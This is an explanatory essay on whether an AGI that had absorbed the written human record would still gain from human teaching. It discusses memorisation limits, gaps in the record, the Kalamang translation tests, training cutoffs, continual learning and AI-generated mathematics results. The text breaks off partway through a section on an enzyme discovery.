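# Whether an AGI that has absorbed existing human knowledge would still have anything to learn from humans

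## The assumption and how to test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The systems that come closest today grew out of large language models, which learn mainly from text, most of it written by people. This makes it easy to assume that once an AGI has learned from everything people have written, no person can teach it anything more.

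The written record here means everything people have put into text, including text that is unpublished or not digitised. Human teaching means a person deliberately giving a system knowledge by explaining, demonstrating, correcting or answering questions. A system that reads a woman's old letters or watches a film of her at work learns from her, but this does not count as teaching because she did not intend to give the system knowledge.

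### What training on text does

In the University of Rochester's *How artificial general intelligence could learn like a human*, computer scientist Christopher Kanan explains that a language model learns by predicting the next word of existing text, over trillions of words, which he describes as "essentially the entirety of human writing available online". Training changes the model's weights, billions of initially random numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains that each round of training adjusts every weight slightly, depending on whether it raised or lowered the probability of the correct answer. Whatever a model retains from a page is therefore stored as small changes to numbers that every other page has changed too.

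A model's training data includes no text from after a certain date, called the training cutoff. Retrieval lets the model look up documents while it answers, but doesn't change its weights.

A model trained to predict a text can learn more from it than its author understood. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this with the astronomer Tycho Brahe in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Brahe recorded planetary positions for years but never found the laws behind them. Training a model to predict each position of Mars that he would write down next would strengthen whatever parts of it worked out how planets move, because those parts would improve its predictions. This is an argument about what is possible in principle, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to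 apply Newton's mechanics. Even if the imagined model explained Brahe's data better than he could, it would still need him or another observer to report a new comet that it had no means of predicting from his journals.

A teacher can find out what a particular student has misunderstood and address it directly, while a writer addresses readers in general and cannot see their mistakes. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) argues that systems that have to coordinate with limited communication may need something like language or teaching. An AGI could read faster than any person, but whenever it deals with a person it has to work at the person's rate, and then a well-chosen explanation may replace a great deal of observation.

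The other difference is in how present systems learn. Developers teach them after the text stage with human examples of good answers and human feedback, but what a user explains to a finished model normally stays in that conversation and doesn't change its weights. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in an October 2025 interview that Simon Willison excerpted on his weblog. Present models lack continual learning, the ability to learn from new experience after main training without losing earlier knowledge. Kanan also counts this among their limits. An AGI may well have this ability, so the failure of present models to retain lessons is poor evidence that an AGI would have no use for them.

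### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the assumption is this:

1. The written record contains what people know.
2. Training absorbs the written record.
3. Therefore people have nothing left to teach a system trained on it.

The objection that training loses information challenges premise 2. A model can fail to produce a fact when asked, even if the fact appeared in its training text. It can also lack a fact recorded in a letter in someone's attic, because the written record is far larger than what developers have collected.

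Premise 1 faces more objections. People act on some knowledge that they have never put into words. Other knowledge is known only to particular people and appears in no source the system can read, such as where a patient's pain began this morning. New knowledge also keeps arriving, so premise 1 could be true on the day of the training cutoff and false a week later. Existing sources also omit some of what people want, because nobody has written down a preference about a choice they have not yet been given. Even if the system correctly guesses what a person would choose, its guess may not have the authority of the person's own choice.

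Even if the record contains everything people know and training has absorbed all of it, the conclusion that an AGI has nothing left to learn from humans is weakly supported. The record also contains many things that people wrongly believed. A specialist who tells the system which of two published claims is wrong has taught it something, even if every sentence she uses was already in the training data.

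None of this shows by itself that an AGI would still have something to learn from humans. It might fill the gaps in the record through experiment, or through its own experience of acting in the world, as the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose in work described in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025). Refuting a premise defeats the argument, but the conclusion could still be true for another reason. Whether it is depends on what "nothing to learn" means.

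### Three readings of "nothing to learn"

On the strictest reading, the assumption is that people know nothing the system lacks. This claim, *nothing extra*, is universal, so one counterexample refutes it, and counterexamples are easy to find. For example, you know what you had for breakfast, and the system probably does not. This refutation is sound but of limited value, because the system may have no use for that fact.

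On a more serious reading, *easier elsewhere*, people know things the system doesn't, but it can get that knowledge, or something equally useful, more easily from another source. For example, a sensor can measure how wet a farmer's lower field is, but asking the farmer may still be the easiest way to learn why the field was left fallow. Because the easiest source can differ from one kind of knowledge to another, no single example will settle the claim.

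On the last reading, *watching is enough*, the system still learns from what people write and do, much as a linguist picks up new slang by listening, but nobody needs to explain anything to it. The human contribution could then be large and permanent even if human teaching were worth nothing.

Statements that sound like *nothing extra* tend to be narrower when read closely. Elon Musk said in January 2025 that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training", as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*. That comes close to asserting both premises, but Musk went on to talk about training on AI-generated text and its risks, and he did not say that people had nothing left to teach. Other estimates also put the exhaustion of data later than he did. Rogelberg cited a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that developers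 would run out of public text between 2028 and 2032, and noted that website owners were closing off material that developers had been using. Sidley (2024) phrased his title, *AI — what happens when there is nothing left to learn?*, as a question, and supposed only for the sake of discussion that models had taken in all recorded history.

Two other sources make weaker claims about particular kinds of human input. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding problems that it set for itself, partly because tasks provided by humans "may offer limited learning potential" in a hypothetical future of superhuman AI. Even if a superintelligent system learned nothing from such tasks, it might still need to ask a person where they feel pain. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post, describes imitation as a fast way to learn until "there is nothing left to imitate" and the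 learner returns to slower trial and error. This limit applies only to imitation, and a learner can learn from a teacher in other ways.

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to stating the assumption outright. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, also on If Anyone Builds It, they write that for a superintelligence "almost no problems benefit from including humans in the mix", because humans would slow the work down. This is a strong form of *cheaper elsewhere*, and it could be true even if people know many things that the machine does not.

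Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, rejects the idea that an AGI would finish its learning in training. "A human being is not an AGI," he said in an interview covered by The Decoder in *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), meaning that people start out without most knowledge and learn continually. He expects something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows rather little and learns professions on the job. But he describes that learning as trial and error, so his view gives little support to the idea that an AGI would need human teachers. Scale AI denies that the era of human data is ending and says that the data is shifting towards rich interactive environments. The company sells human data to AI developers, which is a reason to want other evidence.

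### Where knowledge sits, and what an answer is worth

Deciding between the readings takes some way of saying where a piece of knowledge is and what it costs to fetch. Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Language Model*, supply both. They sort knowledge by what a given model must do to reach it:

- Some is in the weights. The model either answers at once or gets there by reasoning step by step. (The paper counts these separately, which makes five partitions in all.)
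- Some is in documents, and the model needs retrieval.
- Some is in people's heads and not in writing. The paper calls this institutional knowledge, and its example is who in an organisation could best help to get a new product idea approved.
- Some is in neither documents nor heads, and only a new experiment will produce it.

The paper classes anything else as inaccessible. The sorting is relative to the model, so training on medical texts moves knowledge of the symptoms of heart disease from documents into the weights. *Nothing extra* is then the claim that the heads partition is empty for an AGI. *Cheaper elsewhere* allows that partition to be full, provided that the AGI can get the same answers with less effort from documents, reasoning or experiments. *Watching is enough* conflicts with the paper, according to which a model can reach institutional knowledge only by questioning the people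 who have it.

To choose among possible actions, Cooper and colleagues use expected information gain, the amount by which an action should reduce the system's uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, $H$, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a yes/no question to which the system gives "yes" the probability $p$,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

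The expected gain from an action $a$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards. The system picks the action with the highest value of

$$\text{gain}(a) - \lambda \times \text{cost}(a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts. It stops asking once its leading answer is probable enough, or once its budget runs out.

If the system is evenly split between two answers to a question, its uncertainty is 1 bit. After hearing from a person who answers such questions correctly 90% of the time, it is 90% sure. Its remaining uncertainty, $H(0.9)$, is about 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.53 bits. In their tests, Cooper and colleagues set $\lambda$ at 0.1, the cost of asking a patient at 2 and the cost of a Wikipedia search at 1. With those values, asking the person scores 0.53 − 0.2 = 0.33, while consulting a document that is also right 90% of the time scores 0.53 − 0.1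 = 0.43. The document's higher score is an example of *cheaper elsewhere*. The person scores higher only if the document's accuracy falls below about 87%.

If the system instead starts out 99% sure, its remaining uncertainty is $H(0.99)$, about 0.08 bits, and it cannot expect to gain more than that from any answer, even an infallible one. Its expected gain from the person who is right 90% of the time is about 0.025 bits, far less than the 0.2 bits needed to justify asking her. A system that is already nearly certain, with good reason, has little to gain from a teacher, however much the teacher knows.

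Cooper and colleagues tested the rule on simulated diagnosis, with one language model as the clinician and another as the patient. A clinician limited to its own reasoning failed to diagnose lupus in all fifty attempts, as did one limited to Wikipedia. The full method did better than the alternatives and questioned the patient more often than it did anything else. This gives only limited support for the value of human informants, because the patient was a program that had been given the diagnosis, and the clinician began with no information about the case, so reasoning and an encyclopedia could hardly have been enough. Cooper and colleagues also call the costs largely arbitrary.

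The rule also depends on the system's own estimate of its uncertainty. If it is 99% confident about a class of questions but right on only 80% of them, it will estimate that a perfect answer provides at most 0.08 bits of information, while a well-calibrated system would estimate up to 0.72. It will therefore skip many questions worth asking. Kanan's remark that current models typically don't know what they don't know describes this failure. The working version of the method also undervalues answers that introduce new possibilities, because it scores a question by how many of the diagnoses already on its list the answer would rule out, assuming the true one is among them. It gives no credit in advance for the chance that a patient will mention a symptom that suggests a disease not on the list, although raising possibilities the learner hadn't thought of is a large part of what teachers do.

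## What a model retains from the written record

A model can lack part of the written record because it did not retain a text from its training data or because the text was never in that data. A better-built system could retain more, but it would still lack the texts that were left out.

### The size of the record

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about 0.8 of an English word each. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

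The calculation starts from the size of Google's index, roughly 250 billion pages, with around 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, Villalobos and colleagues arrived at 510 trillion tokens. They assumed that 10% to 40% of this was good enough to train on, then multiplied that share by up to five, because a model keeps learning when it is trained on the same text again. The 300 trillion figure therefore includes repeated text. Without the repeats, the same assumptions give roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens of distinct text.

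These figures date from June 2024. The largest training set for which Villalobos and colleagues could cite a size was that of Meta's Llama 3, at 15 trillion tokens. Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and the median forecast was that developers would be using the whole stock by 2028. So in 2024 the premise that a model had absorbed existing human knowledge was probably still false even for the public web, regardless of how much a model retains from its training data.

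### How much the weights can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage by training small models on strings of random tokens. These strings contain an exactly known amount of information, and because they have no patterns, a model can get better at predicting them only by storing them. A string counted as memorised to the extent that it could be encoded in fewer bits with the model than without it. As the training set grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model's weights). For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the total levelled off at around 25 million bits.

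That is the largest model in their table of capacities, and a model with a trillion parameters would be nearly 150,000 times larger. If the ratio still holds at that size, which nobody has shown, the trillion-parameter model can store about 3.6 trillion bits. If a good predictor needs 3 bits on average to pin down the next token, the stock of 300 trillion tokens carries 900 trillion bits, and the model has room for 0.4% of it word for word.

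The percentage is a rough estimate. Leaving out the repeat readings raises it to between 0.6% and 2.4%, while other measurements of capacity lower it. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits for a different family of models trained on random data. By any of these estimates, a trillion-parameter model could recite at most a few percent of the public web.

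A model that stores only part of the information in its training text has not necessarily lost the rest of the knowledge. Ten thousand pages may give the date of the same battle, but the model needs to store it only once. Most of the bits in a page encode the choice of words, which a reader can forget while remembering what the page said. A model that has learned to add doesn't need to store individual sums. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, enough to hold the facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

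That estimate is probably too optimistic for real training. It uses the 2 bits per parameter that a model can store under ideal training, and a web crawl doesn't repeat each fact as often as ideal training does. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites another estimate, by Lu and colleagues, that a model would need about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database of simple facts.

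When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random strings, the models memorised particular passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to replace those passages with general patterns. This suggests that a model short of capacity keeps what many texts share at the expense of details that appear in only a few.

### Rare facts

During training, each page that states a fact pushes the model's weights in roughly the same direction, so a fact that appears on a thousand pages is reinforced a thousand times. If a fact appears on only one page, training on later pages can undo its effect. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that accuracy rose with the count. The paper tested models that are now old, but the pattern has continued in newer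 ones.

Li, at Pine AI, tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although models have become much better at reasoning for their size over that period. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both a computer scientist's field and one of their real works when the scientist had 10 to 50 citations. When Li asked GPT-5 to write obscure questions, about 82% of them fell into the two easiest levels, so he took most of the rest from databases.

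When a model answers wrongly, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be stored there and the question failed to bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate these possibilities. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to supply the missing piece. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them reversed. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. A model passed the recall test if it got all four questions right in more than half of its attempts.

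GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but, without reasoning first, failed to recall 25–33%. Storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. On those figures, they still could not recall roughly a tenth to a fifth of the facts.

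The two studies seem to disagree about whether obscure facts are in the weights. This is partly because Li only asked questions, so the models may have stored some of his missing facts but failed to recall them. The other reason is Wikipedia, which developers favour as training text and many other sites repeat. Even its obscure facts are better documented than the work of a scientist whom hardly anyone has cited, so the 95–98% is closer to a best case than to a measure of how much of the written record models retain.

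In either case the document still exists, so a model that has forgotten a web page can look it up. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found that retrieval made models depend less on how often a fact had appeared in training. Forgetting is therefore evidence against premise 2, but it leaves people little to teach, because a model can get what is on the public web more easily by looking it up than by learning it from a person.

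### Writing that never reaches the training data

Retrieval does not help when nobody has made the document available, and some documents exist only on paper. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes a training set of 242 billion tokens made from almost 1.08 million Harvard Library volumes, 71,335 of which yielded little or no text. The set adds less than 0.1% to a stock of 300 trillion tokens. That percentage is a poor measure of what the books contribute, since a single parish history may hold facts that appear on no web page.

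Digitisation is also very uneven. *Common Corpus* (2025), which gathers public-domain books and newspapers among other material, includes 27.2 billion tokens of Latin books, but only 5.9 billion of Polish books and newspapers combined, and 0.7 billion of Czech ones. These numbers reflect copyright and library priorities as much as the amount people wrote in each language.

Other documents are already digital, but access to them is restricted. A developer can pay for articles behind a paywall, but cannot as easily obtain confidential reports and private correspondence. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold around a quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps about the same. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) estimates stored email at 1,200 trillion tokens, four times the usable public stock. Much of this is chatter,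 though it must also include many of the reasons behind decisions whose results are public. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that anyone could train on it all, because doing so would gravely violate privacy and because the data is split among competing companies.

Some results are also missing from the literature because nobody thought them worth publishing. A chemist whose reaction fails usually doesn't publish the attempt, so a system that has read all of the literature may propose the same reaction as a promising idea. She could save it the experiment by taking ten seconds to say that the reaction failed, or by sharing her notebook, if she had written down what went wrong.

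Coverage varies even more between languages than between libraries. According to Aeon's *Holes in the web*, English makes up 44% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of developers' training text. Hindi makes up 0.2%, though about 7.5% of the world's people speak it, and Tamil, with more than 86 million speakers, makes up 0.04%. The essay also describes research on medicinal plants in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea, in which more than 75% of 12,495 recorded uses were known in only one local language. Because these uses were written down, a system with access to the records could learn them without a speaker, though the essay treats the figure as a measure of what AI systems lack. Whatever the speakers know beyond those records belongs with knowledge that was never written down.

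Writers also leave out what their readers already know. In 2013, Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described this as reporting bias, meaning that how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens. Recipe writers include the step of adding two eggs but not the step of throwing away the shells. A learner that took the text at face value would overestimate how common murders are and underestimate routine events.

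People seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. A large model probably still learns most common knowledge, because somebody somewhere has mentioned it, for instance by complaining about eggshell in a cake. Knowledge shared only within a small group is less likely to appear in text. If all twelve people at a pumping station know that the pressure gauge reads high in cold weather, none of them has a reason to write it down until a newcomer arrives.

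### The Kalamang experiments

Machine Translation from One Book, a test that Tanzer and colleagues introduced in 2024, fills one of these gaps on purpose. It uses Kalamang, a language with "virtually no web presence" (*Cartridges*, 2025). The model receives a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and has to translate between Kalamang and English. The score, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and compares the characters of the model's translation with those of a reference translation.

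*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports the early results for translation into Kalamang. The best of the first models scored 45.8. A linguist working from the same kind of material scored 57.0, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the entire book at once, scored 59.1. These results suggested that a model could learn a language from an explanation of it, as a good student would.

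Aycock, Stap and colleagues doubted this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024). They divided the book into its translated examples, which took up less than a fifth of the text, and its explanations of the grammar. They gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than the one that had scored 59.1. They measured the results with chrF++, which also accounts for word order, so their scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

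| Material given to the model | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English. The whole book scored 3.6 points higher for translation into Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because scores across their tests followed the share of the needed words that appeared anywhere in the material. They found no evidence that the model made effective use of the explanations in translating. This is a fair description of one inexpensive model from 2024, but it is weaker as a claim about what models can learn from explanations, because a statistical fit over a modest number of set-ups could easily miss a small contribution.

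Later results are mixed. Shaw and colleagues repeated the exercise with Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers and little presence online, and had native speakers judge the translations. Example sentences again helped most, and the grammar without them was not enough. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues trained small models to make better use of the language material they received. One model improved from 25.6 to 34.6 chrF on translation into Kalamang, although its training had included no Kalamang. Its material mixed dictionary entries, examples and grammar, so the gain can't be attributed to the grammar alone. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) used a grammar book to generate artificial examples, and the best of many set-ups improved translation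 from Kalamang by 8.8 chrF++ points. Together, these results suggest that present models can use explanations to some extent and that training can improve this skill, which an AGI would presumably have.

Whichever part of the book helped the model, a linguist had to write it after learning the language from people who spoke it. The model needed no speaker once the book existed. But the famous comparison was with a linguist who was not fluent in Kalamang, so the scores of 59.1 against 57.0 do not show how close the model came to a speaker. Aycock and colleagues left out human evaluation because they could not feasibly engage proficient speakers. They also tested whether a model could recognise scrambled sentences, but none of them spoke the language, so they could not guarantee that every scrambled version was ungrammatical, which a speaker could have settled in one conversation.

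### What greater ability would cure

An AGI could have far more storage than present models, or it could look up what it had forgotten, such as a date on a public web page. When leading models reason before answering, they already recall about half of what they otherwise miss. People are therefore unlikely to teach an AGI much by reminding it of things it has forgotten.

Missing sources are a harder problem, and intelligence helps with only part of it. An AGI could work out what happens to the eggshells, because that follows from things people have written about eggs. Other facts can't be deduced, such as the year in which an institution began. In Li's example, general knowledge may narrow the year to about 500 possibilities, which leaves about 9 bits of uncertainty that reasoning can't remove. Similarly, a system that had mastered every other language might make a better guess than most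 people at the Kalamang word for fish, which is *sor*, but it would still have to find out.

An AGI could often find what it doesn't know in a document, and would then need people only to give it access. Someone has to scan the book or unlock the archive, but that person doesn't have to understand the contents. This is not teaching under the definition used here. People do have something to teach when a document no longer exists but someone remembers its contents, or when ten thousand boxes survive and the archivist knows which one to open.

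## Knowledge produced after training

A system that had read and retained every document would still not know what people wrote the next day. Current models are out of date before anyone uses them, because developers spend weeks or months on training after the cutoff, then more time on human feedback and testing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, as of 29 October 2026, the latest cutoff a developer had published for any model Epoch had tested was June 2026.

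The published cutoff date is also a poor guide to what a model knows about the months just before it. People write about an event for years, so less has been written about recent events by the cutoff. If a town elects a new mayor four weeks before the cutoff, the training data might contain fifty pages that name her and five thousand that name her predecessor, and the model will often give his name. A web archive collected in 2026 also holds many pages last edited in 2019 or earlier.

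A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it is reliably informed, differs by subject. Football results reach the web within minutes, and thousands of sites repeat them. The results of a clinical trial may take a year to reach a journal and several more to reach textbooks, and few pages may ever discuss them. The same model can therefore be a few weeks behind on football and several years behind on the treatment of a rare disease.

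### Looking up what is new

In retrieval, a program turns the user's question into a search, ranks the results, and copies the most relevant passages into the model's context, which is the text a model can take in at once. The model then answers using both those passages and what it learned in training. This means the model can use a new law within minutes of a parliament publishing it, no matter when its training ended.

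Retrieval can also turn up things that experts have missed. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that the company's GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had instead found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had not known about those papers. Weil had misread the word "open" on the website. Bloom used it for problems that he personally knew no solution to, but OpenAI's researchers took it to mean that nobody knew one. Although they could read the website, they needed Bloom to tell them what he meant by the word.

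A model may also fail to search because it treats outdated information, such as last year's tax rate, as current. Some changes affect questions that don't mention them. When a court redefines who counts as an employee, this affects advice on holiday pay, but a search for "holiday pay" may return only guides that predate the ruling. A good employment lawyer would read those guides differently afterwards. An AGI could probably avoid most of these mistakes by searching routinely, since searching takes few resources.

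### Changing the weights

Continual learning would let a model apply a new court ruling in every later answer, as a lawyer does. The obvious way to achieve this is to keep training the model on new text, but that changes the same weights that hold the rest of its knowledge.

A model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show this. It computes its answer from two inputs, $x$ and $y$, as $ax + by$. Training has set both weights to 1, so the inputs $x = 1$, $y = 1$ give the correct answer, 2. The model is then trained on a new example, in which $x = 1$, $y = 0$ should give 3. Because $y$ is zero, $b$ has no effect on this answer, so training changes only $a$, which rises to 3. The new answer is now correct, but the old one has become 4. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Setting $a = 3$ and $b = -1$ would satisfy both cases, but training will find those values only if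 the old example stays in the training data.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old text with the new, but each update then takes more computation. They can also protect the weights that matter most for old knowledge, which leaves less room for new knowledge, or add weights for each batch of new material, which makes the model grow. Or they can train a new model from scratch with a later cutoff.

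Correcting a single fact in a model may leave related answers wrong. Suppose a firm moves from Leeds to Cardiff, and a developer adjusts a model's weights until it answers "Cardiff" when asked where the firm is based. The model may still name a Leeds station when asked which railway station a visitor should use. The weights contain no single entry for the firm's location that the model uses for every related answer. The adjustment made "Cardiff" more likely after one sort of question, but the answer about the station depends partly on other weights. A developer can have the model write out the consequences of the move and then train it on those too, but nobody can list every consequence in advance.

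As of late 2026, developers were still publishing fixed knowledge cutoffs for their leading models, which would make little sense if the models were learning continuously. The models in Epoch AI's tests did have what Epoch calls persistent memory, a tool for keeping information while they worked. This tool works more like a notebook than like learning, because it helps only when the model rereads the right note. OpenAI and Anthropic may have better methods that they haven't released. An AGI might well have solved the problem of learning continuously, but it could still learn only what had reached it in some form. How much of that has to come from people depends on where the new knowledge comes from.

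### What people decide

When a parliament passes a law or a shop sets a price, it creates a new fact. Before then, even a system that knew everything about the past could only predict that fact. If the system gives a bill an 80% chance of passing, it can refine that estimate by studying the members' past votes, but it can't know the result until they vote.

A system will need people for facts such as laws and prices for as long as people decide them. It will rarely need people to teach it these facts, because it can read the laws that parliaments publish and the prices that shops display. As algorithms set more prices, people will create a smaller share of these facts.

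Some questions in mathematics are of this kind too. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a machine-made solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid can break down. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the company's agents took about 88 hours to reach the result and another 17 to put it into a form that a computer could check. A good enough system could determine on its own whether the proof is valid, but the Clay Mathematics Institute decides whether to award the prize. The institute called the problem "apparently" solved, and its rules require a long deliberation. OpenAI's model can't deduce the institute's decision from mathematics, but it could learn it by reading the announcement.

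Conventions are harder to keep up with by reading, because people often change what they do before anyone updates the rule. A hospital ward may stop using a form in March while its handbook still requires it in June. A nurse who tells a new system about the change teaches it something it could not have read. If the system can watch the ward, it will work out the change itself after a few shifts, so the nurse's explanation saves some time and perhaps a few mistakes.

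### Discoveries in mathematics

Mathematics should be the field where a machine needs people least, because proving a theorem doesn't require a vote or observations of the world. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested how far current models can get. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 open problems on his website for their interest and difficulty. To solve one, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

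Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results of 1 September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other leading models solved none. Epoch also ran extra attempts with Astra, most of them on larger budgets, which brought its total to five problems at a cost of more than $220,000. Astra solved two of the five every time it tried, and the other three only in some attempts. It solved none of the remaining problems in 172 attempts.

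The scores are low partly because the proofs had to be written in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. Some of the failed attempts may have contained a good idea that the model could not formalise within its budget.

Even five solutions are enough to show that new mathematics doesn't have to come from people. Nobody knew a proof for any of these problems in August 2026, so Astra can't have learned the answers from its training text, and nobody helped it during the attempts. By 29 October, Epoch's count of solved problems had risen to 17, including solutions by people and other systems. Many of them came from a single OpenAI release.

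On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in fields from geometry to computer science. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an unreleased internal model, which used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking for an average result. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating the claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

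The manuscripts are at very different stages of checking. OpenAI withdrew three within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain serious errors. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

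The ones with sound Lean proofs are probably new knowledge, but it would be a mistake to count all 722. Even for a sound Lean proof, the computer has checked only that it establishes a particular formal statement, not that this is the statement mathematicians had in mind or the one the accompanying paper proves. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, by a route the paper doesn't describe. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

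OpenAI's work on the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium problem, led to a sharper dispute. In a 1,147-page manuscript, the company claimed to have made part of the mathematics behind particle physics rigorous. It left a committee of physicists to decide when to release the manuscript, and they have now released it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, describes the committee's assessments so far as mainly checks that the Lean code matches the claims in words. The post also rejects OpenAI's description of one part as completing the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, because the construction has no Higgs field. Rerunning the code can't settle that objection, which depends on what physicists mean by the Standard Model. Physicists have written about that at length, so an AGI could presumably have raised the objection itself.

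People have also noticed an unintended result in a proof by OpenAI's model. In December Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* relayed a New Scientist report that one of OpenAI's papers settles a harder problem than the one it was written for, about how large a circuit must be to carry out certain computations. The outside researchers who noticed this included Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University. If he had told the model, he would have taught it something about its own work. This is a real contribution, but a later system could plausibly check each new proof routinely against every open problem it knows of.

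People also supplied the questions. Bloom chose the 68 problems in the benchmark, which Erdős and others had thought of long before. But even this contribution may be shrinking. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested the model was posing its own problems. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

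### Discoveries about nature

A system can't establish a fact about an enzyme by proof alone, because someone or something has to make observations first. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had discovered a new enzyme system by searching observations that scientists had already made, in databases of DNA collected from soil, the ocean and other habitats.

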